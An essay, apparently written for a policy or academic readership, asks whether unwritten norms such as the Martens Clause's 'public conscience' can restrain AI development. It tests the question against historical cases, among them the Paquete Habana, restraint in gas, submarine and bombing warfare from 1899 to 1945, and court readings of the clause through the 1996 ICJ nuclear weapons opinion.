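# Can public conscience constrain AI development when no binding rules exist?

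## What counts as an unwritten rule, and how to tell whether it restrained anyone

Treaties are written agreements that bind the states that join them, but governments, armies, scientists and companies also work under limits that no treaty imposes. Some of these limits are unwritten law. Others are declarations, professional codes, company pledges, moratoria (agreed or self-imposed halts, usually meant to be temporary), or a widespread feeling that certain acts are wrong. The Martens Clause, which states first included in a treaty in 1899, keeps people under the protection of custom, humanity and "public conscience" where no treaty rule applies. Lawyers still dispute what public conscience contains and how to measure it.

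Whether unwritten rules restrain anyone is an old question, but it now matters for AI because no treaty limits how capable a system a company may build. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen argue in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions* that governments are moving too slowly towards an enforceable international regime, and that weaker instruments must shape AI in the meantime. History offers some evidence on whether they can. For more than a century, armies and later firms have faced limits that nobody could enforce. Sometimes they held back, but at other times they only seemed to, because they had no wish to go further.

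### From treaty to opinion

A treaty binds only its parties, while customary international law, which is unwritten, binds states in general, including those that signed no treaty. The United States, for example, has never ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea but accepts large portions of it as custom, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law.

Under the UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2018), a customary rule requires both a general practice among states and *opinio juris*, the belief of states that they follow the practice because the law requires it and not just from habit or convenience. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, but it need not have lasted for any set time. A state that objects clearly and persistently while a rule is forming is not bound by it. The *Draft conclusions on identification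 of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), by the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on the subject, also requires both elements, since practice without the belief is only usage and belief without practice is "mere aspiration". For the same reason, a vote at the United Nations cannot create custom by itself, although it may be evidence of what states believe.

The classic example of an unwritten rule is the sparing of coastal fishing boats in war. In April 1898, American warships blockading Cuba captured two small Spanish-flagged fishing boats whose crews did not know that war had begun. A district court condemned the boats as prizes of war, and they were auctioned for $490 and $800. No treaty protected them, but in *The Paquete Habana* (1900) a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held both captures unlawful. The majority traced the practice of sparing coastal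 fishermen to orders the English king gave in 1403. An English judge had called it "a rule of comity only", meaning courtesy, in 1798, but the majority held that a further century of general assent had turned it into law. The owners received the sale money and damages. The three dissenting justices considered the exemption an act of grace, and quoted an earlier chief justice who thought that a government might disregard such a usage, though not "without obloquy", meaning public condemnation.

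That dissent fairly describes everything below custom. Soft law usually means declarations, principles, codes and pledges that state expected conduct without creating a legal duty. Wallach and colleagues extend the term to insurance requirements, laboratory procedures and ethical conditions for publishing research. They also note that soft law can precede a treaty and let states try out a commitment, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did. The International Law Commission is still working out the legal status of such texts when states write them. Fife (2026), in *Non-legally binding international agreements*, presented a provisional definition under which such an agreement "as such" creates no rights or obligations under international law. The words "as such" allow for the possibility that the agreement may still guide the reading of a treaty, or bind a participant under its own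 domestic law.

Most of this does not apply to companies. The Commission's drafters deliberately excluded private entities from their definition, and under the General Assembly's text, firms' conduct does not count as practice that forms custom. If every AI company in the world kept the same promise for twenty years, that alone would not create a customary rule. States would have to adopt the practice themselves and come to regard it as law.

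A norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct, whether or not it is law. A taboo is a norm so strong that people hardly consider the forbidden act an option. A general who weighs the consequences of breaking a norm and decides against it is respecting the norm. If the act were taboo, nobody would present it to the general as an option to weigh. Moral opinion is looser than either, since people may think an act wrong without expecting anyone to refrain from it.

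A state that breaks a treaty or a customary rule commits a legal wrong. The injured state may go to court, if a court has jurisdiction, or take countermeasures, which are steps that would otherwise be unlawful. The International Law Commission distinguishes these from retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts such as embargoes, reduced diplomatic contact and the withdrawal of voluntary aid. Retorsion requires no earlier breach of law, so a government can respond to the violation of a non-binding declaration with an embargo, provided that no trade agreement or other obligation forbids it. The difference between hard and soft law therefore matters less to a rich state with trade and aid to withhold than to a poor state with nothing to withdraw, which may have no means of pressure except a legal claim.

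Soft law has no built-in penalty for non-compliance. K4D's *Shaping the Future of AI* counts this as an advantage because it makes participants easier to attract. It also makes a long list of signatures weak evidence of restraint. Moral opinion that has not been written into any code gives people reasons to protest, resign, boycott or vote, but no claim to bring.

### How a rule without force could still act

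The oldest mechanism is fear of retaliation in kind. France abandoned its fishing truces in ordinances of 1681 and 1692. According to a French jurist, it did so because its enemies kept carrying off French fishermen while their own fished in safety. Game theorists call this situation a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides do better if both hold back, but each does better still by cheating once. Suppose that a season of mutual sparing is worth 3 to each country, that seizing boats while the other side spares them is worth 5, and that a season of mutual seizure is worth 1. A country that cheats gains 2 at once and then loses 2 in every later season. If it values each season at a fraction *d* of the one before, the future losses come to 2*d*/(1 − *d*), which equals the gain when *d* is one half. The country does better by holding back if *d* is above one half and by cheating if *d*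 is below it, for example because the war is about to end. Fear of retaliation in kind can't restrain a country with no fishing fleet, because it has no boats to lose.

Goldsmith and Posner (1999), in *A Theory of Customary International Law*, think this kind of reasoning explains custom without appeal to a sense of duty. They studied neutrality, diplomatic immunity, maritime jurisdiction and prize (the law of captured ships). They concluded that most supposed rules reflect a coincidence of interest, in which states behave alike because each would have acted that way anyway. Repeated dilemmas between pairs of states, or coercion by a strong one, account for the rest. Guzman (2006), in *The Promise of International Law*, reviewed a later book by the same pair. He accepted their premise that states are rational but denied that it justifies their pessimism about international law, because law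 can change the consequences of an act and a self-interested government will respond to them. *Translation of Common Sense* adds that a precedent may constrain a state now and still serve its interest in the long run.

Guzman makes the stronger argument about whether rules can matter, but Goldsmith and Posner are right to ask what a state would have done without the rule. The answer determines how far a historical case applies to AI. If a state held back because its enemy could retaliate, the case gives little reason to expect restraint when the people at risk have no such power.

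Reputation works more diffusely, because a government or company that breaks its word in one matter may be trusted less in the next negotiation. But others have to learn of the breach, so reputation offers little protection against work done in secret.

Courts can enforce an unwritten norm by awarding compensation when it is broken, as one did for the owners of the fishing boats. But that judgment came in January 1900, well after the fighting had ended, so it could only have restrained later captains. Legislators, voters or coalition partners can act sooner, by making a permitted act too politically damaging for a leader who is considering it.

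Inside an organisation, professional habit may matter more than any of these. In 1846 the commodore blockading Mexico's east coast instructed his captains to leave Mexican fishing boats alone, so they did not have to form their own views on international law. By the 1880s, according to sources the U.S. Supreme Court collected, naval textbooks in Austria and Spain taught the exemption as a universal custom or a principle of law. But the American navy, which took the two boats, published lectures in 1895 and again in 1898 that denied it was a rule. One pair of captures proves little, but it is what one would expect if training matters.

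Companies face pressures that navies do not. Engineers with scarce skills can refuse a project or leave, customers can go elsewhere, investors can sell, and insurers can decline to cover a product. These pressures all depend on what the people involved want. *Soft law 2.0*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, similarly describes soft law as relying on "the alignment of incentives". When a company's largest customer asks for what a code forbids, commercial pressure works against the code.

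### Developing, deploying and using

A limit can apply at three stages. Development covers research, testing and building. Deployment means putting a technology into service, by issuing it to troops or releasing it to customers. Use means operating it, such as firing a weapon. The fishing-boat rule limited only use and did not lead any navy to build fewer warships.

Under many of the famous weapons norms, armies declined to fire certain weapons while their governments kept making and storing them, sometimes in growing numbers. A record of non-use is therefore poor evidence that public opinion can stop anyone from building something. This matters for AI because a company can use a new model internally before any customer sees it, and a norm that governs only release would not restrict that use.

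### Four questions

Restraint means holding back from something one can do and has reason to do. Much of what is called restraint doesn't meet this definition. William Hall, an English writer on international law whom both sides cited in the fishing-boat case, doubted that any state had ever spared such boats "under circumstances of inconvenience to itself". If Hall was right, the rule was real law but had hardly restrained anybody. Four questions help to distinguish restraint from what only looks like it.

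1. Was the actor free of a binding duty? If a treaty, a customary rule or a domestic statute already forbade the act, the case shows what law can do and leaves open what opinion can do without it.
2. Was the actor able and tempted? It needed a working technology and something to gain.
3. Did it hold back under pressure, and for how long? A promise kept through a lost battle or a bad financial year tells more than one kept in comfort.
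4. Do other explanations suffice? The usual candidates are fear of retaliation, low usefulness, cost and immature technology.

The fourth question needs care because a norm can also act through retaliation and cost. The test is whether the deterrent would have existed without the norm. An enemy who would shell your ports even if there were no rule deters you independently of the norm. But a boycott that starts because a company broke a public code depends on that code, so its deterrent effect counts as an effect of the norm.

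Restraint is especially strong evidence of an unwritten rule when it continues after the other side has stopped reciprocating. In January 1801 Britain resumed seizing French fishing boats, complaining that France had turned some into fireboats and pressed fishermen into its fleet. Napoleon denounced the seizures but said France would not retaliate. Fear of losing boats cannot explain that, since Britain was already taking them. However, this restraint was tested for only eight weeks before a new British ministry relented, and Napoleon may have found it useful to appear magnanimous.

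Evidence on these points is seldom clear, because complying with a prohibition mostly means not acting, and the International Law Commission warns that inaction is hard to interpret. The Commission gives more weight to conduct that goes against a state's clear interests or burdens it heavily, which is why temptation and pressure matter here.

Internal records written before anyone had to justify a decision come closest to showing why someone held back, but even they can mislead. The day after the second capture in 1898, the American admiral asked Washington for authority to hold Spanish fishing crews as prisoners. The Secretary of the Navy replied that boats running the blockade, or likely to aid the enemy, could be detained. The Supreme Court majority inferred that both men thought peaceful fishermen were exempt. The dissenters thought the telegrams were about prisoners and were consistent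 with lawful capture of the boats.

Comparing actors can help when their motives are unclear. If two armies had the same weapon and the same military need, but only one faced an enemy able to reply in kind, the difference in their conduct helps show how the threat of retaliation affects behavior. To study attitudes, researchers use survey experiments, in which they give randomly chosen groups different versions of a scenario and compare the answers. They might change whether a weapon is lawful or how well it works. Random assignment makes the cause of any difference fairly clear, but what respondents say about an imagined strike can still differ from what a commander does in a real one.

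An invented case illustrates these questions. A company builds software that can imitate anyone's voice from a short recording. An industry code discourages members from selling such tools without the speaker's consent, but no law forbids the sale, so the company has no binding duty to refuse. In January a chain of call centres offers $40 million for the software. The company is clearly tempted, but the software garbles regional accents until April, so for those three months it can't really deliver. From April it could sell, but it refuses for eleven months, even through a round of layoffs. The following March it sells after learning that a rival is about to win the contract.

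Immature technology explains the delay only from January to April. The insurer's threat to withdraw cover might explain the rest, but a competitor with the same insurer and the same warning sold a similar product in May. The board's minutes show that it was worried instead about losing two hundred engineers, who had cited the code and threatened to resign. Losing them would have hurt the company, but without the code they would have had no shared rule to defend. On this evidence, the code probably delayed deployment by eleven months, through its influence on the company's employees. It had no effect on development, because the software was finished before anyone objected.

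## The Martens Clause and the conduct of two world wars, 1899 to 1945

### A compromise over civilians who fight

Tsar Nicholas II proposed a peace conference in 1898, and twenty-six states met in The Hague from 18 May to 29 July 1899. UNIDIR's *The role and importance of the Hague Conferences* recounts that a meeting in Brussels in 1874 had produced a non-binding declaration on the laws of war, which a private association of jurists updated in a manual six years later. The delegates at The Hague turned much of this soft law into a binding convention on land warfare, but they could not agree about civilians who take up arms against an occupying army.

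The larger military powers wanted to treat civilians who took up arms against an occupying army as *francs-tireurs*, irregular fighters whom an army could execute. According to Crawford (2006), in *The Modern Relevance of the Martens Clause*, the smaller European states wanted them treated as lawful combatants. Small states had good reason to care, since they were more likely to be occupied than to occupy another country.

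Fyodor Fyodorovich Martens, a jurist in the Russian delegation, found wording that both camps could sign. He had collected reports of atrocities during the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71 and concluded that governments needed to write down the laws of war themselves to prevent endless reprisals. But *The origins, causes and enduring significance of the Martens Clause*, an admiring Russian account of his career, still describes the clause as a "spontaneous compromise". The clause, which went into the convention's preamble, provided that civilians and soldiers would "remain under the protection and empire of the principles of international law" in cases that the convention's regulations did not cover. Those principles came from custom ("the usages established between civilized nations"), "the laws of humanity" and "the requirements of the public conscience".

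Ticehurst reports in *The Martens Clause and the Laws of Armed Conflict* that the Belgian delegate objected to some of the draft provisions but voted for them once the conference had adopted Martens's declaration. The clause did not settle whether an occupier could shoot an armed farmer. In 1914 the German army invaded Belgium and killed more than 5,000 civilians, largely on the claim that *francs-tireurs* had fired on its troops. The clause did little to restrain Germany, the first great power with a reason to ignore it, even though Martens had written it to address armed resistance by civilians under occupation.

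Later treaties kept the formula but changed its wording. The 1907 version of the convention replaced the "requirements" of the public conscience with its "dictates". The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 repeated the idea in their articles on withdrawal, so that a state that left would still be bound by the underlying principles. In 1977 the drafters of Additional Protocol I moved the clause from the preamble to the first article, which the Bodleian Libraries guide to the subject describes as a promotion. They also replaced the usages of "civilized nations" with "established custom". The old phrase had done real damage by then, because governments used the idea of civilisation to decide which enemies deserved protection from gas.

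### Gas, from the 1899 declaration to the Geneva Protocol

The 1899 conference also adopted three declarations on particular weapons. States that joined them agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years, not to use bullets that expand in the body, and not to fire projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. Nobody had yet developed a gas shell. According to Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, delegates accepted the gas declaration largely because they did not expect it to matter. The declaration applied only in wars between states that had joined it, and stopped applying if any other state entered the war.

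On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened about 5,700 cylinders and let the wind carry 150 tons of chlorine into the opposing trenches. The gas killed roughly 1,000 soldiers and injured another 4,000. The 1899 declaration banned projectiles that spread gas, so releasing it from cylinders arguably complied with the wording while defeating the purpose. The Germans also disputed the reasoning behind the ban, arguing that gas was no crueller than blowing men apart with howitzers. The Allies soon used gas too. By the armistice, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 1997), gas had caused over a million casualties, including more than 100,000 deaths.

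Price and Tannenwald trace the postwar move to ban gas partly to exaggerated warnings about future attacks, not only to revulsion at these numbers. Chemical firms and army gas departments in Britain and the United States spread these warnings to win tariffs and protect their budgets. Opponents of gas were using the same frightening images, and the campaign fed demands for a ban. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a committee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon and forbidding its use only against cities and other large groups of non-combatants. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban on first use anyway. Other delegates went along, once more believing that the ban was neither new nor very important.

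The same treaty never entered into force because France objected to its rules on submarines, but its gas article became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibited the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. The Protocol declared that the "general opinion of the civilized world" had justly condemned gas, and that the ban should bind "alike the conscience and the practice of nations". This is close to Martens's public conscience, applied to a particular weapon. The Protocol left states free to make and store gas, and many reserved the right to use it in retaliation. The United States and Japan signed but did not ratify. In the American debate, Senator David Reed complained that the ban would force soldiers to blow up or bayonet "the next savage race" they fought, instead of blinding it with gas for an hour and disarming it.

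Moon (2008), in *The development of the norm against the use of poison*, traces the norm much further back, to a taboo on poison that military manuals used to distinguish soldiers from criminals. That taboo may explain why so many delegates found a ban easy to accept, but it doesn't explain why gas was used in 1915 despite it. It is also compatible with Price and Tannenwald's argument that luck and political miscalculation produced the written ban.

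### Large stockpiles, little use

The main powers held modest stocks of gas when war began in 1939, then enlarged them enormously. SIPRI's *The Rise of CB Weapons* (1971) puts wartime holdings or production at about 135,000 tons of chemical agent for the United States, 70,000 for Germany, 35,000 for Britain and 7,500 for Japan. The combined stocks far exceeded the amount armies had used in all of the First World War. Apart from scattered incidents, the main powers never used gas against one another.

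The absence of gas warfare in the first two years of the Second World War was hardly restraint. At the end of 1939 each side wrongly suspected the other of being ready to start it. Germany lacked the protective equipment for gas warfare in Poland and France. SIPRI estimates that until 1941 or 1942, stocks were too small for first use to be practical except as a last resort.

Gas was also difficult to use. A change in the weather could multiply the amount an attacker needed by ten or twenty, and some agents contaminated ground that the attacker's own troops had to cross. Hermann Ochsner, the general who commanded Germany's chemical troops, wrote after the war that gas would have slowed the fast armoured advances of 1940 and 1941 and strained already overstretched supply lines. Later, when German officers proposed gassing partisans out of caves and tunnels, the high command feared giving the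 Allies an excuse to use gas everywhere, at a time when Germany was losing control of the air. Churchill had threatened in May 1942 to gas military targets throughout Germany if Hitler used gas against the Soviet Union.

Ochsner was writing for the US Army in 1948–49 and had good reason to make his former superiors look prudent. A Soviet account contradicts him on one point. According to it, German forces sealed the exits of quarries at Kerch in the Crimea in May 1942 and pumped in gas, and mass graves there held more than 3,000 bodies. If that account is right, German restraint was weaker where the victims could not retaliate by bombing.

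The temptation to use gas grew as Germany began to lose. In the autumn of 1944 the senior Nazis Robert Ley, Joseph Goebbels and Martin Bormann wanted to use the new nerve gases, which the Allies did not have. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, later testified that he had diverted raw materials from the gas factories to prevent this. By his account, Hitler suggested at a military conference that gas might stop the Soviet advance, and dropped the subject when nobody agreed. Speer testified as a defendant at Nuremberg, so his account of his own role needs some caution. The regime was murdering prisoners with gas in its camps on an industrial scale, so moral disgust cannot explain why it held back from using gas in battle, and fear of Allied bombers is a much better explanation.

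Britain also considered using gas. When German flying bombs threatened London in 1944, some officials proposed gassing the launch sites. The plan failed mainly because it would have diverted aircraft from the invasion of France, and General Eisenhower firmly opposed it.

Several incidents might have started a gas war. In September 1939 a mustard-gas mine at a bridge near Jaslo, in Poland, injured fourteen German soldiers. The Germans sent Ochsner and two others to investigate. They concluded that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and Germany used the incident for propaganda but did not retaliate with gas. At Anzio, in Italy, a German shell reportedly hit an Allied gas dump and sent a cloud towards the German lines, and the Allied commander warned his opponent that the release was unintentional. Both sides could treat these events as exceptions because each knew that the other was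 not otherwise using gas.

### Enemies who could not reply

Italy had ratified the Geneva Protocol without reserving a right of reprisal, but in December 1935 it began gassing Ethiopian troops and civilians. Ethiopia had no gas, few masks and no air force capable of striking Italy. Italian officials argued that Ethiopia had shown itself unworthy of "the rank of a civilized nation", whereas the Germans in 1915 had defended gas as humane. The League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, imposed limited sanctions, but these did not stop the attacks or prevent Italy from annexing Ethiopia in May 1936.

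Japan used gas in China repeatedly from 1937. Its army relied heavily on a sneezing and vomiting agent, which it called "special smoke" in its manuals. In one operation a Japanese division lit between 6,000 and 7,000 smoke candles along five kilometres of front and advanced about three kilometres under the cloud. At Ichang in October 1941, Chinese troops had taken the city and were attacking the ridge beyond it when the Japanese shelled and bombed them with a mixture of mustard gas and lewisite, another blistering agent. An American evaluation quoted by SIPRI describes the Chinese soldiers as barefoot or in straw sandals, without masks or protective clothing. Many of the reserves died, and the Chinese had to abandon the attack.

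Against American troops, the same army used gas only in small attacks that junior officers or individual soldiers apparently made without approval from Tokyo. This is close to a controlled comparison. Japan had not ratified the Protocol, and its commanders knew from experience that gas worked. But the United States could have retaliated with far more gas than Japan had, while China could not retaliate at all.

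Price and Tannenwald explain the colonial pattern somewhat differently. In their view, gas had become a mark of uncivilised conduct, so industrial states found it harder to use on one another and easier to use on peoples they ranked as uncivilised. Their explanation and deterrence predict nearly the same pattern here, because the peoples whom Europeans and Japanese looked down on also lacked chemical industries.

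American conduct in the Pacific is harder to explain by fear of retaliation. The United States had joined neither the 1899 gas declaration nor the 1925 Protocol. By 1944 Japan had little means of retaliating, and its soldiers were fighting from caves and tunnels, where Price and Tannenwald argue gas would have been enormously effective. In June 1943 President Roosevelt publicly promised that the United States would not use gas unless its enemies did so first. General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, raised the idea of limited gas attacks in May 1945, a month after Roosevelt's death, but the United States never carried them out.

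### Submarines and bombers

The rules for submarines were much more exact. Under the London Naval Treaty of 1930, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship without first putting the passengers, the crew and the ship's papers in a place of safety. Lifeboats counted as safe only if the weather was good enough and land or another vessel was near. The rule made exceptions for ships that persistently refused to stop or resisted a search. A protocol of 1936 restated the rule and invited every other state to join. More than forty states, including Germany, had agreed by the outbreak of war.

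On 3 September 1939, hours after Britain declared war, a German submarine torpedoed the liner *Athenia* without warning and killed more than a hundred people. The captain had disobeyed orders, apparently mistaking the liner for an armed cruiser. But the German navy then gradually loosened its restrictions, and in August 1940 it declared a zone around Britain in which it would sink ships on sight. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

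The rule was hard for submarine crews to follow. A submarine that surfaced to stop a ship gave up its main protection, and many merchant ships now carried guns and radios. Submarines also had no room for a liner's passengers. Even so, it is striking that the United States abandoned the submarine rule, which it had ratified, on its first day at war, yet kept throughout the war to a gas rule that it had not ratified.

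Bombing had the weakest rules. When states renewed the 1899 balloon declaration in 1907, Germany and France, among others, did not join. In 1923 a commission of jurists from six countries drafted rules that would have forbidden bombing meant to terrorise civilians and allowed attacks only on military objectives. Governments never adopted them. On the day Germany invaded Poland in 1939, Roosevelt asked the warring states not to bomb civilians in undefended cities. Britain, France and Germany all agreed, but German aircraft bombed Warsaw heavily that month.

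Britain and Germany nevertheless avoided bombing each other's cities for about eight months. The day after German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam in May 1940, the British cabinet approved raids on industrial targets in the Ruhr. In August, German crews dropped bombs on London, probably by mistake, and Britain responded by bombing Berlin. Germany turned its bombers on London in September. By February 1942 British bomber crews had orders to target the morale of German civilians, and Allied raids later burned Hamburg, Dresden and Tokyo. American aircraft firebombed almost every important Japanese city before August 1945, and commanders regarded the atomic bombs as a continuation of that bombing.

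At Jaslo, investigators could identify a stray gas mine as an exception because the rule was simply "no gas". Air raids supposedly aimed at factories, by contrast, constantly hit houses, so neither government could tell whether the other had made an error or changed its policy, and each had a motive to assume the worst.

### Military culture, stigma and fear

Legro (1997), in *Which Norms Matter*, compared the rules on gas, submarines and bombing to test whether states obeyed stronger norms better. He measured a norm's strength by its specificity (how clearly it defined what was forbidden), durability (how long it had lasted and how it had survived earlier challenges) and concordance (how widely states endorsed it in treaties and diplomacy). On these measures, the submarine rules were the strongest and the bombing rules the weakest. If strong norms produce restraint, submarine crews should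 have shown the most.

They did not, and Legro proposed that the pattern was better explained by organisational culture, meaning the beliefs within an army, navy or air force about the right way to fight. A service built around a weapon pressed to use it whatever the rule, while one that disliked a weapon found reasons not to use it. Germany's submarine service saw attacks on merchant shipping as its purpose. Britain's navy thought in terms of battleships, and its submarines largely kept to the rules for seven months after Germany had begun breaking them. In the air, Britain pressed for escalation. Its bomber force existed to strike the enemy's homeland, while the German air force had prepared mainly to support armies. Neither country's army had much enthusiasm for gas.

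Legro's explanation fits all three weapons better than one based on the strength of the norms. But British restraint with submarines is weaker evidence than it looks, because the naval blockade had left few German merchant ships to attack. The explanation also risks being circular, because it is easy to conclude afterwards that a service's culture favoured whatever the service did. Legro replies that prewar doctrine, training and equipment are independent evidence of the culture, and for the two air forces they are.

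It is harder to explain where an army's culture comes from. Price, writing with Tannenwald, agrees that armies were unprepared for gas but denies that this explanation is separate from the norm against using it. They argue that legal and moral opposition between the wars kept gas from becoming a normal weapon. Without that opposition, officers would have trained with it, generals would have planned around it, and its use might have become routine. On this account, what Legro called culture was the norm operating inside the military.

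SIPRI's history supports both views in part. It attributes the armies' lukewarm attitude partly to the weather and the supply burden, which would have discouraged generals even without treaties. But it also mentions the political drawbacks of large gas programmes and the decisions of some governments, against the wishes of some officers, never to use gas first. The norm probably had some influence on military preparation, but we can't tell how much from this evidence, and Price and Tannenwald's imagined world of routine gas warfare remains a guess.

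Deterrence also struggles to explain why gas was not used. In 1940 fear of retaliation did not stop Britain and Germany from bombing each other's cities, but neither dropped gas, which the same aircraft could have carried. Price and Tannenwald ask why states should have feared retaliation with gas more than retaliation with incendiaries, especially as masks and protective clothing made gas one of the easier weapons to defend against. They answer that decades of condemnation had set gas apart and made its first use a recognised threshold. A simpler explanation is that commanders expected bombing to help them win and doubted that gas would. Neither explanation can be ruled out for Europe, although the second is weaker for the Pacific, where gas could have helped against troops in caves.

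In Duck of Minerva's *Taboo or not taboo* (2013), an exchange on a blog about international politics, Price accepted that stigmatizing gas had helped make "conventional" weapons seem normal, but he still thought the taboo worth keeping. In BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, a history broadcast, he said that governments that used gas but refused to admit it had strengthened the idea that its use was aberrant. He also said that people never got used to pictures of gassed civilians as they did to pictures of bombed ones.

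### The four questions applied to gas

| Case | Free of a binding duty? | Able and tempted? | Held back under pressure? | Do other explanations suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany against the Allies, 1939–45 | No, it had ratified the 1925 Protocol | Able from about 1941, strongly tempted in 1944 | Yes, until defeat, apart from the reported killings at Kerch | Largely, through fear of Allied air power |
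| Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–36 | No, it had ratified the Protocol | Yes | No | No restraint to explain |
| Japan in China, 1937–45 | Only in part, since it had accepted the 1899 ban on gas shells | Yes | No | No restraint to explain |
| United States against Japan, 1941–45 | Yes, of any treaty specifically on gas | Yes, at least from 1944 | Yes, until Japan surrendered | Only in part |

Germany's long restraint, the most famous case, is weak evidence of the power of public conscience, because Germany was bound by treaty and faced an enemy that could retaliate with terrible harm. Italy had the same treaty duty but didn't face the same danger, and it violated the treaty within months of going to war.

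The American case is better evidence, but shipping limits could have discouraged a large gas campaign even if nobody had objected to gas. Plans for the invasion of Kyushu, in southern Japan, set aside 32,000 tons of gas weapons for sixty days of retaliation, and the military chiefs estimated that striking first would take four times as much. Moving that quantity across the Pacific would have competed with everything else the invasion needed. Shipping is a less convincing reason for refusing small attacks on individual caves, where Roosevelt's promise and the army's dislike of gas probably mattered more. Roosevelt did not have to make that promise, and it is hard to imagine him making it without the public condemnation of gas that followed 1918.

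The promise covered only the use of gas, and American factories went on producing it throughout the war. They built up the largest stock that SIPRI could document for any country.

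## What courts have made of the Martens Clause since 1946

After the Second World War, prosecutors and governments began citing the Martens Clause in court, and judges had to decide what it meant. Lawyers now read it in three main ways. On the narrow reading, it only confirms that customary law still binds states where a treaty is silent. On the moderate reading, judges should also use humanity and public conscience to interpret unclear rules, and should not treat a treaty's silence as permission. On the broad reading, humanity and public conscience are themselves sources of law, so a weapon could be illegal even if no treaty or custom forbade it.

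Britain and the United States defend the narrow reading. Their best argument is that international law binds states because they consent to it, and no state has consented to be bound by "public conscience". Christopher Greenwood, a British international lawyer, adds that the phrase is too vague to support a separate rule. Distefano and Henry, in *Final Provisions, Including the Martens Clause*, call the narrow reading the "lowest common denominator", because it is the only one that lawyers generally accept. But this reading gives the clause almost no effect, since custom would bind states without it.

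The Italian lawyer Antonio Cassese took the moderate position. The German military manual is close to it, warning that an act is not necessarily permissible just because no treaty or custom expressly forbids it. This reading largely avoids the problem of consent, because judges must resolve an ambiguous rule, and if they choose the more humane meaning they are still applying a rule that states accepted.

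Ticehurst makes the political case for the broad reading. If states are bound only by rules they consent to, those that own a weapon can block any ban on it by refusing to join treaties and objecting to new customary rules. Other countries can pass resolutions at the United Nations but can't turn them into law. Ticehurst thinks the Martens Clause gives those countries a say, because public conscience belongs to everyone.

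### Nuremberg and Nicaragua

The Supreme Court of Norway cited the clause in February 1946, when it confirmed a Gestapo official's death sentence. *The Humanization of International Law* (Meron, 2006) reports that lawyers at Nuremberg used it to answer the complaint that the Allies were punishing Germans under laws made after the event. In the 1947 trial of Nazi judges and legal officials, it served as extra authority for treating the deportation of civilians as a crime under existing customary law.

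The most quoted passage comes from the Krupp case of 1948. An American military tribunal tried Alfried Krupp and eleven other officials of his family's steel and arms company, mainly for plundering occupied countries and using forced labour. The judges called the clause "much more than a pious declaration" and a "legal yardstick" for cases that the Hague rules did not cover. Taken literally, those words support the broad reading of the clause. But the Hague rules already protected private property under occupation, so the judges did not need public conscience to convict anyone of plunder.

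In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that hears disputes between states, relied less on established rules. Nicaragua had sued the United States over its support for rebels and the mining of Nicaraguan harbours. The court judged American conduct by "fundamental general principles of humanitarian law" without examining how states behaved in practice. *The Martens Clause and Military Necessity* (Hayashi, 2008) suggests that the clause may have replaced custom as the basis of these principles. Meron criticised the court for offering so little evidence. Even so, the judges did not invent a prohibition, because the minimum standards they applied also appear in the Geneva Conventions of 1949.

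### The nuclear weapons opinion of 1996

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the ICJ whether international law ever permitted the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Twenty-eight states sent written statements and 22 spoke at the hearings that led to the court's opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996).

Russia argued that the Martens Clause was redundant because it was meant to apply only until states had written a complete code of war, which Russia said they had done in 1949 and 1977. The argument was weak, because states had put the clause into the treaties of both years. Britain accepted that the lack of a treaty ban did not prove nuclear weapons lawful, but said that the clause could not prove them unlawful either, so opponents would have to find a customary rule against them. The United States added that no such rule could form over the objections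 of the nuclear states.

On the other side, Nauru asked the court to consult declarations by experts in the laws of war, including experts with no link to any government. Solomon Islands maintained that general principles of humanity could bind states without their consent. Australia argued that standards change, citing the gas declaration of 1899 and the later Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. It said nuclear weapons might no longer be compatible with public conscience, even if they once had been. Australia was an American ally, so states did not divide simply according to their ties with the nuclear powers.

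The judges agreed unanimously that no rule specifically authorised nuclear weapons, and found by eleven votes to three that no rule comprehensively banned them. They split seven to seven on the central question, which the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, decided with a casting vote. The court concluded that using nuclear weapons would "generally" violate the law of armed conflict, but that it could not say whether their use would be lawful in extreme self-defence, with a state's survival at stake.

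In the tied vote, only three of the seven judges who opposed this answer thought that using nuclear weapons was always illegal. The other four included judges who thought it could sometimes be lawful, and Shigeru Oda, who had opposed giving any opinion.

The ICJ majority used the clause mainly to confirm that humanitarian law covers nuclear weapons. As Hayashi explains, this mattered because Britain and France had declared that Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on international wars, applied only to conventional weapons, but customary law still bound them. When the court then called nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with humanitarian law, Meron thinks it was applying the established rules that armies must distinguish civilians from soldiers and must not cause unnecessary suffering, rather than condemning the weapons on grounds of public conscience. The court also saw a conflict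 between an emerging belief that nuclear weapons were illegal and the "still strong adherence to the practice of deterrence", and the clause did not resolve it.

The majority also remarked that the clause had been "an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology". People who want to apply the clause to new inventions like to cite this remark, but Ticehurst points out that it gives little guidance on how to do so. The remark is also historically doubtful, because Germany had accepted the clause well before it released chlorine at Ypres.

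### Judge Shahabuddeen's dissent

Mohamed Shahabuddeen, a judge from Guyana, gave the fullest defence of the broad reading in his dissent. His colleagues had treated the clause as a rule of customary law. He argued that a rule must require something, and that the clause would require nothing if it only pointed to other rules that would bind states anyway. He also thought the Belgian delegate had dropped his objections in 1899 because the delegate believed the clause itself gave the protection missing from the disputed articles.

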